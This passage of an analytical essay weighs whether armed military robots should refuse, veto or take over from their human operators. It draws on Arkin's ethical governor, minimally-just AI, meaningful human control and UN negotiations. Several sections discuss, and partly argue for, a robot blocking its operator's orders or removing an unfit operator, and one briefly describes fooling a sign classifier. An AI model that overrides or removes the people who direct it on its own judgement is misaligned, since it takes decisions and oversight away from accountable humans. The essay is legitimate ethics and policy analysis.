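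Giving the robot the final decision on firing would also remove the benefit of requiring both the robot and the operator to agree. In the calculation above, that requirement reduced wrongful shots to 1 in 1,000. If the robot could also overrule the operator's refusal and fire, its judgement would settle every case, and wrongful shots would rise to 5 in 100, the same as for the robot alone and more than for the operator alone.

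A defender of robot force could point to a gunman shooting villagers while the operator sits frozen at his screen. Holding fire would keep the robot within the law but leave the villagers to die. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the robot recognising the gunman. Belloni and colleagues think machines have great difficulty telling combatants from civilians, because many relevant features depend on context. For example, a villager shooting back would look much like the gunman.

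*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reported that 59 percent of respondents to an online survey thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, but 56 percent rejected an autonomous robot taking human life. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked technology and robots, so the results don't represent public opinion. They do show that even people who like robots can support a robot's right to refuse orders without supporting its use of force.

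### Who decides when the rules conflict

Gros and colleagues give the operator authority in ethical conflicts, with the robot serving as a "handrail". But they also let the robot remove an operator who behaves immorally. These two rules seem to contradict each other, because the operator and the robot are most likely to disagree about what is immoral during an ethical conflict.

One way to reconcile them is to use Gros and colleagues' distinction between "morality", which means principles of right and wrong behaviour, such as a rule against killing, and "ethics", which means the reasoning people need when rules conflict or no rule applies. The robot would enforce the clear rules, and the operator would decide everything else. If the operator aimed at an unarmed child, the robot would block the shot. If he had to choose between two lawful ways of stopping a truck, it would give him information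 and leave the choice to him.

The division fails if the software treats every clause of the contract as equally binding. For instance, a soldier who meets an armed civilian may have to break either an order to spare civilians or an order to neutralise anyone armed. A robot that enforced both orders would have grounds to take control from him whichever one he broke, even though Gros and colleagues wanted to leave this kind of case to him.

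Ranking the clauses would resolve this example. The laws of war come before any order, and they protect a civilian who takes no part in hostilities even if he carries a rifle. They would therefore override the order to neutralise him.

Proportionality is harder to enforce because the rule itself requires weighing civilian harm against military gain. Gros and colleagues want the handrail to enforce this principle too, although they observe that no set of rules can cover every situation. The robot could reasonably block a strike that would kill a hundred people to destroy one empty truck. But if it blocked a strike whenever its estimate differed from the operator's, it would be making the decisions that Gros and colleagues reserve for the operator.

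Another difficulty arises if the robot removes an operator for a clear breach and then meets a real dilemma. The rule for dilemmas returns authority to the operator, whom the robot has just judged unfit. If the robot keeps authority instead, it must resolve the dilemma itself, because the arrangement includes no one else who could decide.

The two rules can therefore work together, provided that the robot intervenes only in clear breaches and only by withholding fire, and that a second human is available to decide whatever remains. Gros and colleagues don't set these conditions, and their proposal is broader. In their planned experiment, they expected the robot to take authority and then produce the morally correct behaviour itself.

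### What the robot would do on the village road

The operator on the village road would meet several of the triggers, because he is exhausted and his order to fire on the stone-throwers breaks the rules of engagement. The contract requires the robot to stop the shot.

Letting the robot take over the steering is harder to justify. If it backs away, it protects its cameras from the stones but leaves nobody watching the man at the culvert, and a convoy is due in an hour. If it stays, it may lose the cameras and be unable to watch him anyway. No clause in the contract settles this, so by Gros and colleagues' rule a human should decide. The operator has just ordered an attack on a crowd, so the decision falls to the commander, who can halt the convoy, ask for another view of the culvert or put a rested operator at the controls.

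Giving the robot authority to fire would add nothing useful here. The stone-throwers aren't threatening anyone's life, and nobody has verified what the man at the culvert is doing. A robot that applied the rules correctly would hold fire after taking over, just as it would if it had only refused the order.

The case is harder before the robot reaches the village, when the operator is already exhausted but has given no unlawful order. A robot that acted on its operator's tiredness alone would take control then and arrive at the crowd with no human directing it. The robot could instead alert the commander while there was still time to find a replacement.

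## The view that the robot should only be able to withhold fire

If refusing the order to fire is enough to protect the crowd, designers could let the robot refuse without letting it take control from the operator. With only this veto, the robot could stop a shot but not start one. An exhausted or vengeful operator would still choose whether to attack, but he couldn't shoot anyone the software ruled out.

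### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a detailed check of this kind, the ethical governor, with a grant from the US Army. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. They meant it for a robot that selects its own targets. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor can block the proposal before it reaches the weapons. The same program could check a human's order if engineers fed it the order instead of the robot's proposal.

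The governor works from a list of constraints. Each has a logical condition, an explanation in plain words, its source in the law or in orders, and a switch that turns it on or off. Some constraints forbid an attack. For example, the rule protecting cultural property blocks an attack when the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints drawn from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. Those drawn from the rules of engagement go into temporary memory for each mission.

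Other constraints, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", oblige the robot to attack. In Arkin's design, the robot may attack only if the mission's orders include such an obligation for that kind of target, even when no constraint prohibits the attack.

Before the robot releases a weapon, the governor applies four tests:

1. Identification. The robot's sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds fire. It may move to get a better view.
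2. Prohibitions. If any active prohibition applies, the robot holds fire. If the target has surrendered or is out of action through wounds, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.
3. Obligations. At least one obligation to attack must apply. Otherwise the robot holds fire.
4. Collateral damage. The software searches for a way to hit the target that does the least harm to everyone and everything else.

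In the last test, the software starts with the most effective weapon on board. It tries each release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage from the rest. It then compares the lowest estimate with the collateral damage that the target's importance justifies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. If the estimate is too high, the software tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot holds fire.

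This scale stands in for the rule of proportionality, and Arkin's team described its values as purely hypothetical. It leaves the hardest judgements to people, who have to score the target and decide how many deaths count as "low". It also permits the highest category of damage against any level 5 target, although the law does not accept unlimited civilian harm for any class of target.

### What the simulations showed

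Arkin's team published two demonstrations, both with a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. They programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one case, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a zone where the mission allowed attacks, but the software classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In the other case, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected bomb positions that would have damaged either building. It then found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack because the target's importance justified limited collateral damage.

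The demonstrations show that the program applies its rules correctly once it has the facts, but not that a robot could obtain those facts. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and neither demonstration included a fighter in civilian clothes, a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender. The team also didn't compare the governor with human operators facing the same scenes, so we can't know from the simulations whether people with a governor would break the law less often.

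In the convoy case, the governor also did more than withhold fire. It selected the weapon and where to release it, which helped put the people in the taxi at risk rather than others. To limit the governor to a veto, designers would have to let the collateral-damage test only accept or reject the operator's own shot. The software could still suggest a less harmful shot, which the operator could ignore by not firing.

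### The responsibility advisor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a companion program to the governor, the responsibility advisor, which makes the operator accept and take responsibility for the governor's rules before the mission begins. He enters his name, his military identity number and the date of his last training, and a server checks them. He then picks a mission from a list that his commander has approved. He has to accept the obligations to use force one at a time, each shown with news stories about similar cases. He also reviews any prohibitions that have changed since his training. He then types his name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

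During the mission, people can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | The weapon can't fire |
| Hold fire | Force fire | The weapon can fire once two people have authorised it |
| Fire | None | The robot fires |
| Fire | Stop fire | The weapon can't fire |

Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the override to stop fire is "like a big red button". A single operator can use it immediately, without reading an explanation.

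The override to force fire is deliberately slow. The screen lists every prohibition that the shot would break, explains how the software identified each one, and restates the relevant law if the operator asks. He must acknowledge each violation separately. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations. The program records the override and notifies higher authorities, including military lawyers. Arkin hoped that the prospect of a legal review would discourage unlawful attacks. The paper also proposes sending the record to international authorities, which many armies would surely resist.

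Arkin and colleagues justify this override with an argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of an imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. They take this to mean that a human might have to make that choice, but a robot never should. Even so, they generally advise against using the override to force fire, and suggest it "may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system could err only by failing to fire.

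### Does forcing fire defeat the purpose?

The override gives the final decision back to the people whom the governor is supposed to check. Requiring a second person to authorise it helps if the operator is exhausted or angry and his superior isn't, but much less if the superior gave the unlawful order, because he also provides the second authorisation. The main safeguard is then the written record, which will deter only people who expect the lawyers to act on it.

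The software will make mistakes, which is a better reason for the override than Walzer's. It may classify a man as a civilian when the operator can see him aiming a rifle. But Arkin and colleagues' procedure has the operator lift the prohibition, even though he agrees with the rule and disputes only a fact. A narrower override would let two people correct the fact for a single shot but let nobody at the console suspend the laws of war. An operator could still lie about what he saw, but his statement would be on record along with the video. This narrower override would preserve most of the governor's purpose, unlike one that can set aside the law itself.

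Both versions are slow. If soldiers are under fire, the operator may have only a few seconds, which is hardly enough to read a list of violations and find a superior, yet such emergencies provide the best case for an override. When there is time to consult a superior, there is often also time to get a better view or move people out of danger.

Arkin and colleagues suggest a still weaker check for an operator who is firing the weapon directly. The system warns him that the shot appears unlawful, and he has to pull the trigger a second time to fire. This may catch a hasty mistake, but an operator who wants revenge can still take the shot.

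There is little evidence about how people would use these checks. Arkin and colleagues tested the pre-mission steps with an experimenter playing an untrained user in two missions. One was based on a real decision in 2006 not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the other on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the relevant rules in both. Further experiments addressed whether reading the rules makes operators obey the law. A tired operator might click through the screens without taking them in. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he got little or no feedback from the defence department and didn't know whether it would ever use his design.

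### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much smaller check than Arkin's governor, which they think attempts too much because reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is prone to error. Their "minimally-just" AI would recognise only a short list of things that a weapon must not hit, and would stop a human-ordered attack on any of them. The list covers protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and people who are surrendering or out of action. For example, a missile that detected a red cross where its operators expected an ammunition store would abort the strike.

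Supporters of this view think software that can only withhold fire is easier to build than software that makes full legal judgements. The designers give it a small number of fixed prohibitions, so it has less to interpret. It doesn't have to decide whether an attack is necessary or weigh deaths against military gain, because people have already made those decisions in the normal targeting process. And since it never starts an attack, it can't choose a victim by mistake, as software that also handles obligations to attack could.

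Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that some items on the list are harder to recognise than others. The red cross is meant to be visible from a distance, and a hospital's position can go on a map. Surrender is harder to recognise because a soldier may raise his hands, drop his rifle or wave a shirt, possibly in smoke. Galliott and Scholz mention surrender beacons, which would give the weapon a signal to detect, but only if the surrendering soldier is carrying one.

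One of their own examples shows how easily the short list grows. They say AI in weapons might prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The train carries no protected symbol, and the bridge may be a lawful target. Deciding whether to abort requires judging whether the deaths on the train would be excessive compared with the value of the bridge, which is the proportionality judgement they wanted to leave out. A designer could avoid that judgement by programming the weapon to abort whenever it detects a passenger train, but this rule would be stricter than the law.

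The design also deals better with mistakes than with crimes. The weapon refuses only when it detects a protected object that the strike's planners did not expect. It could therefore save a hospital they had missed, but it would not stop a commander who knew about the hospital and chose to attack it. Galliott and Scholz report no trial of this conceptual design, so how often it would catch even the mistakes is unknown.

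### When both sides hold a veto

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who also writes about automated driving, argues in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016) that giving a weapon the power to refuse need not conflict with the demand for meaningful human control. He separates two meanings of "control": commanding something completely, and being able to check it. Meaningful human control, he suggests, falls between them. A human must do more than fail to stop an attack, but his decision to attack can be necessary without being sufficient, so that the human and the machine each hold a veto.

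Smith worries that the slogan of human control will make robots that can only withhold fire harder to adopt. If people come to believe that a human is always the best judge of when to fire, they may distrust a robot that stops a person from firing as much as one that replaces the person. He finds the same attitude in road traffic. Few cars have devices that limit their speed or stop a drunk driver from starting the engine, though these could make roads much safer. An amendment to one international treaty treats drivers as able to control their cars if they can override or switch off the automated systems, some of which exist to keep people safe. Smith also cites the early Cold War, when the US Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a war.

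These comparisons support the idea that people undervalue restraints on themselves, but they don't establish that a restraint on a gun would work as well as one on a car. A governor has to interpret a street full of people, which is much harder than measuring a single chemical, as a breathalyser lock does.

Smith also warns that restricting force and initiating it can become hard to tell apart. His example is the cluster munition, a bomb or shell that releases many smaller explosives. In a basic one, these may explode on anything, while in an advanced one, each is designed to detect and attack a single target and to disable itself if it finds none. Engineers could add more restrictions, so that each explosive shuts down near a hospital or explodes only beneath a certain kind of vehicle. Each restriction spares someone, but with enough of them, a human releases the weapon over a wide area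 and the software determines what it hits. Smith makes the same point about Israel's Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars and dives into them. It could count as a machine that attacks radars, or as one that restricts a human's attack on the whole area to the radars in it.

One way to distinguish a veto from target selection is to ask whether the human's order would be lawful if the filter failed. An order to fire at a particular man whom the operator has identified as a gunman would still be lawful. An order to fire at everyone on the road except those the software excludes would not, because without the software it would be an indiscriminate attack. In the second case the software is selecting the targets, even though it can only block shots. The robot has a veto only if the operator has chosen a specific target and has lawful grounds for attacking it before the software runs its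 check.

Operators could also blur the line by their habits. Smith expects that someone who trusts the machine to block unlawful attacks may be more willing to start one. A careful operator might then become a careless one who presses the trigger to find out what the software will allow. (Whether this would cancel the benefit of a veto depends on how many violations it prevents, which is a separate question.)

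### When the robot wrongly refuses

A veto can fail by blocking a lawful shot that someone needs. Smith acknowledges that if a restrictive system misses a threat, it could leave a combatant unable to defend himself or others, and he thinks this makes restraints on soldiers' weapons hard to argue for in practice.

Suppose a robot escorts soldiers on foot. Its software wrongly blocks 5 in every 100 lawful shots, and in 1 lawful shot in 10 somebody's life depends on firing immediately. If errors were equally likely in urgent and non-urgent situations, the software would block a life-saving shot once in every 200 lawful shots. But errors are probably more likely in urgent situations, which tend to be confused, with smoke, movement and people close together. The true rate could therefore be considerably higher, and soldiers who had seen such a shot blocked would look for a way to disconnect the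 veto.

Part of the reply is that a robot needn't protect itself, and Arkin and colleagues argue that it should value civilian lives above its own existence. If a robot patrolling alone wrongly holds fire, the army may lose only a machine. The reply works only when the robot patrols alone, because soldiers it escorts may die if it refuses to fire.

Another reply draws on Galliott and Scholz's shorter list. A weapon that refuses only when it detects a red cross or a surrender should block far fewer lawful shots than one that must confirm every legal requirement, but it would also let through more unlawful ones. Designers can't reduce both errors just by moving the threshold, so they would do better to match the veto to the job. A robot guarding a road by itself could have a broad veto, while a robot covering soldiers could have a narrow one, with other weapons at hand in case it fails.

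### Faked signs of protection

If a weapon won't attack anything marked with a red cross, an enemy may paint one on an ammunition truck. Using a protected sign to deceive an attacker in this way is perfidy, which the laws of war prohibit, but an enemy willing to break the law can protect the truck with little effort.

Galliott and Scholz reply that their weapon would refuse only when the sign was unexpected. If intelligence officers already know that the truck carries ammunition and a false emblem, they can take this into account when they plan the strike. They could also ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine, and a bright symbol meant to be seen would make the fraud easier to find. If an enemy paints the truck after the strike has been planned, the weapon will still refuse to fire, but the enemy mostly gains time. This arrangement has the weakness described above, since planners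 who can dismiss a false red cross can also dismiss a real one.

An enemy might also try to fool the software's image recognition. In experiments from 2017 and 2018, researchers put markings resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and an image classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign every time. Another team found that a detector, which first locates the sign within a larger scene, identified it correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz find the second result reassuring. But both experiments are too old to be strong evidence about current systems, and a detector's resistance to one trick doesn't show that it would resist others.

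If an enemy hid a real red cross from the software, the strike would go ahead as it would have without the veto. That seems to leave nobody worse off, unless the operator had stopped looking for red crosses himself because he trusted the machine to find them. Galliott and Scholz argue less convincingly that an enemy who shoots at the weapon's sensors shows that the target isn't humanitarian, so the check is no longer needed. Fighters beside a hospital could also shoot at a missile while patients were still inside.

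### Who writes the rules

Whoever writes the constraints decides in advance what a soldier's weapon will not do. That person may be far away, may have misunderstood the mission, and won't be in danger if the weapon withholds fire at the wrong moment. A private supplier could end up with this power over an army. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Amodei explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled for the department by two votes to one in September, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Another court had struck down a parallel designation a month earlier.

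The objection is much weaker if the army writes the constraints itself. Arkin and colleagues want the people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, to take responsibility for them and test them before use. The operator would also have read the obligations before the mission, so a refusal should surprise him less.

But an army, like a company, can write bad rules. It might set the identification threshold too low or rate every target at level 5, and the governor would then approve attacks it should block. Galliott and Scholz propose making the code and training images public and having states examine the software in the legal review that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Publication would help enemies look for weaknesses, but Galliott and Scholz expect the system to become more secure as its developers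 fix those weaknesses.

Giving the robot only a veto also limits the power of whoever writes its rules. A bad rule could stop the operator from firing but couldn't make him fire. If the robot could attack on its own judgement, a bad rule could lead it to kill someone no operator had chosen to shoot.

### A veto on the village road

A governor that worked as intended would block the order to fire on the stone-throwers as a breach of the rules of engagement. If the operator insisted, he would have to read the violations and ask his commander for a second authorisation. The commander would then learn that his operator wanted to shoot at a crowd with boys in it, and could replace him.

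Minimally-just AI would probably let him shoot. The villagers display no protected symbol, they aren't at a protected site, and they are throwing stones, which the software wouldn't classify as surrender. Designers could add a ban on shooting people who have no visible weapon, but then the software would have to decide what counts as a weapon, which is close to the kind of judgement that Galliott and Scholz wanted to avoid.

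Suppose the operator gives up on the crowd and orders a shot at the man by the culvert. The governor would block that order too, because nobody has verified the target. The refusal may leave a bomb in the road, but there is still time to halt the convoy, and the operator can steer the robot to a better view.

The operator also controls the steering, so he can drive the robot at the villagers. The robot is heavy enough to crush people, and a veto over the gun would not prevent that. The designers could extend the veto to the tracks, so that the robot stops whenever somebody is in front of it, but thirty villagers could then hold it in place for as long as they stood there.

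## The view that authority over force must stay with humans

A veto over the gun would stop the operator from shooting the villagers, but he could still drive the robot into them. A commander could prevent both by taking him off the controls. People who think authority over force must stay with humans prefer this remedy because they believe a human has to decide on any use of force against people. If one human is unfit to decide, they think another should do it.

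Supporters include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro, and states such as Austria, Brazil and Panama. They appeal to the laws of war, human dignity and the importance of context. These arguments are much stronger against a robot that fires than against one that refuses to fire.

### Law, context and dignity

The laws of war impose duties on states and people. A robot can't have such duties, so a commander can't fulfill his own by handing them to a robot. After a meeting of experts in August 2017, the ICRC concluded that the intent of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the consequences of the specific attack, and that it isn't enough for humans to have built the weapon and switched it on.

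Proportionality is a reason to keep authority over force with humans, because it requires someone to estimate the civilian harm from an attack and compare it with the military gain. A commander who switches on a weapon that may attack anything in a district over the next month can't do that for any single attack.

This doesn't settle how close to the shot the human has to be. A soldier who launches a guided missile can no longer steer it, but he can foresee where it will land. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, the ICRC's delegate accepted in a UN debate in September 2026 that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but said it does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

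Asaro goes further in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), where he argues that nobody may delegate the decision to start using lethal force to an automated process. He compares killing with punishment. A court can't replace its judge with a program, because the accused is owed a person who considers the particular case, and Asaro thinks someone about to be killed in war is owed this too. The comparison is imperfect, since soldiers may kill enemy combatants without a trial. It works best for people whose status is in doubt, such as the man at the culvert, whose right not to be attacked depends on what he is doing.

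An attacker needs to know the setting to judge what someone is doing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that searched for that bus would still attack it. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, so a weapon that attacks only those is much less likely to hit something civilian. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to such objects and ban any weapon that a person's presence can trigger. It thinks an autonomous weapon aimed at people would put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk in almost any realistic battle.

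Better machines would weaken the argument from context. The argument also depends on the operator knowing the context, and an operator who sees a road through one cracked camera may know little more than the software does.

The argument from dignity applies however well machines perform. Asaro holds that each killing deserves human attention because of the moral weight of taking a life. If a machine selects and kills a soldier, the killing wrongs him even if he was a lawful target whom a human would also have shot, because no person considered whether he should die.

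Critics reply that artillery crews rarely consider the individuals they kill either, and that most people would care more about surviving than about who made the decision. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least chose to attack that place at that time and can give his reasons. They would find it harder to explain why being killed by an enraged operator is more dignified than being killed by a machine. If dignity requires that someone decide for acceptable reasons, having a human at the controls doesn't guarantee it.

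### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and people have disagreed about it since. The ICRC suggested that control could count as meaningful if it is enough to keep each use of force a human's own intentional choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) define it by what it must achieve. Its aims include making it possible to hold people to account and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. They think the most crucial problem is to establish which "control privileges" belong exclusively to human operators. That is a question about authority in Tessier and Dehais's sense.

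Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven worked out the most detailed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is his own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of machines and the people who use them:

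- Tracking. The system's behaviour must change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the relevant facts around it. If the commander would want the gun to stay silent when a child walks into view, it must stay silent when a child does.
- Tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

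Having a human decide when to fire does not guarantee either condition. If the exhausted operator angrily orders the robot to fire on the stone-throwers and it obeys, its action reflects his anger rather than the army's reasons for its rules of engagement. A robot that reliably refused the order would track those reasons better.

The same conditions could also permit much more than Asaro would. A robot with no operator might satisfy both if it held fire whenever its commander would have wanted it to, and if the commander understood it well and accepted responsibility for it, even though no human approved any of its shots. So two people who demand meaningful human control can still disagree about whether a human must approve each attack.

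### What the robot may do

Asaro and Sharkey object to machines that decide to kill but accept machines that help a human avoid an unlawful attack. Sharkey wants computers to do what they are good at, such as searching large amounts of data, while a person deliberates about the target. Asaro proposed in *Modeling the Moral User* (2009) that engineers study how soldiers make ethical decisions and build systems that help soldiers make them well. A display that warned the operator about a nearby school would fit both proposals.

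A robot that refuses to fire does more than warn its operator, but most of the arguments for human authority don't apply to refusals. The laws of war restrict attacks and rarely require them, so the robot takes on no duty under those laws by refusing. It also doesn't offend the dignity of the person it spares. Smith's arrangement, in which the human and the machine each hold a veto, therefore keeps most of what supporters of this view want to protect.

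People still disagree about whether a human may override a robot's refusal to fire. The argument from context applies here, because software that misreads a scene can wrongly block a shot as well as wrongly take one. Someone who trusts human judgement for that reason will want humans to be able to override the refusal. Someone concerned mainly with dignity has less reason to want this, except when a wrongly blocked shot would have saved a life.

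Takeover is different if the robot may then fire, because no human would have decided on the attack. Asaro and the ICRC reject such attacks.

### Replacing an unfit operator

People who hold this view would respond to an unfit operator by aborting the attack and giving control to another human. On an armed robot, the software or a colleague in the bunker could notice that something is wrong. The gun would then go into a safe state, and the commander would receive the order and the live video. The commander could let the attack proceed, cancel it or put someone else at the controls. The replacement would take over the steering and cameras as well as the gun, so the first operator couldn't use the robot as a battering ram.

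Armies need no new law for this, because a commander can already relieve a subordinate. Unlike a robot, a commander also has duties to prevent violations.

It matters who starts the transfer. If the robot holds fire and alerts the commander, and the commander removes the operator, a human has made the decision. If the software automatically cuts the operator off and connects the commander, that is a takeover, even though the robot gains no power to fire. This is much less objectionable than a takeover that lets the robot shoot, but a false alarm would still remove an operator who was making lawful decisions, perhaps while soldiers depended on him. Alerting the commander avoids this but takes longer.

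Keeping an operator in reserve needn't take many extra people. Suppose ten operators are on duty, each is unfit 2 percent of the time, and one rested operator stands by for all of them. At least one of the ten would be unfit about 18 percent of the time, but two or more would be unfit at once, which is more than the reserve could cover, only about 1.6 percent of the time. These figures are invented and assume the operators become unfit independently. After a week of night attacks, they would all be tired at once, and the reserve might be tired too.

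A second human can also fail. He sees the scene through the same camera, and he may first hear about it from the person he is replacing. If the commander gave the unlawful order, referring it back to him achieves little. Jamming can also cut off everyone at once, and the gun must not fire when that happens.

### Cummings's objection to last-moment control

Sharkey uses Mary Cummings's Tomahawk experiment to argue against quick approval, but Cummings, a US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, concludes from human error that the human decision should come earlier. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that a human who makes the final decision under time pressure, with too much information and too little of it reliable, is "very far from meaningful human control". Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and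 react. She supports her position with two American mistakes.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. The human crew had final control over the release, but their job was to fly to the correct release point. They hadn't picked the target and had little chance of noticing that it was wrong.

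In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. They shot both down and killed all 26 people on board. One controller on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. A government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the shooting.

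Cummings infers that the most meaningful human decision is choosing in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes to replace meaningful human control with two layers of "meaningful human certification". A senior official certifies that the target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. Separately, the manufacturer and the military have to prove, through rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. She would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

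Under this standard, Cummings accepts the Tomahawk missile, which can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a fixed, well-mapped building to within about a metre. In 2019 she rejected autonomous attacks on moving or unexpected targets because computer vision was too unreliable and engineers didn't know how to test it for mistakes. Humans had to keep that job for the time being, but she thinks armies would be obliged to use a machine if tests ever showed it was better at the job. Asaro would still object to its use.

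Cummings's two cases support the first half of her argument better than the second. They show that a human with final control can kill the wrong people. But the embassy bombing was a failure of certification, since a team had days to check the target and still approved the wrong building. Cummings concedes the mistake and replies that the line of accountability was clear, but that did not prevent the deaths of the three journalists. Someone who recognised the embassy on a live picture could have saved them.

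The helicopter case suggests the value of a second check, though it doesn't show that a machine would have identified the Black Hawks correctly. The pilots might have held fire if their missiles had needed a signal confirming that neither controller knew of any friendly aircraft in the area. That requirement would have been a veto, and the pilots would still have decided whether to shoot.

Neither case involves an angry or vengeful person, so certifying the weapon wouldn't help with the operator on the village road. The army would also have to certify him, and a certificate from last spring wouldn't show that he hasn't slept for two nights.

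Larry Lewis, of the US research organisation CNA, also argued that involving humans more broadly may work better than having them decide the final engagement, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*. He gave examples of poor human judgement leading to unwanted deaths.

### Directives written before deployment

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian philosopher Kate Devitt proposes recording such early decisions in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Commanders would deliberate before the mission and write down what the autonomous system may do in which circumstances. Devitt has in mind missions that move too fast for a human to follow or last too long for anyone to stay alert.

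A directive of this kind is attractive where operators may become unfit, because people write it while they are rested and have time to consult a lawyer. One weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient decides about her own body, while a commander would be authorising force against people who have not agreed to it, some of whom might be civilians he never expected to be there.

The main objection to both Cummings and Devitt is that nobody can properly approve an attack without knowing its circumstances. In the ICRC's example, the bus was a lawful target when someone approved the strike but had become a civilian vehicle by the time the strike came. A careful author might add a clause about buses but could not anticipate every way a street can change. The duty to call off an unlawful attack also requires someone or something to monitor the attack.

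Supporters of advance approval can answer that the law has never required perfect foresight. Singapore made this point in the UN debate, saying that the legal standard is based on a weapon's expected effects. It also said that a human can't usefully intervene when an air-defence system has only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

How well advance approval works depends on how much can change between the approval and the shot. A ship's crew who switch on a missile defence at sea can predict what it will hit, because very little besides a missile flies towards a ship at that speed. On a village road, the approval can be out of date as soon as a child steps through a gate. Advance approval is therefore most defensible for short missions in small areas against military objects. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to much the same conditions.

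### The talks in Geneva

Governments have had the same argument about when humans should exercise control. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the treaty's expert group asked in 2025 whether humans could exercise control indirectly, for example before a system selects a target.

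*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel's delegate objected at the September 2026 meeting that the word order made it easy to read the phrase as a demand for ongoing human control while the system operates. Israel preferred "control and human judgement", which could cover decisions about design, planning and activation. Canada thought control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

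Campaigners wanted to keep the draft's practical measures. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, Bonnie Docherty listed them:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
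- an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate the weapon

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later presented it to a committee preparing the treaty's review conference, in a session transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for putting it into practice. The UN's transcript of 3 September shows that, to reach consensus, he had removed a paragraph that dealt, among other things, with manufacturing, because states couldn't agree how binding to make it. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

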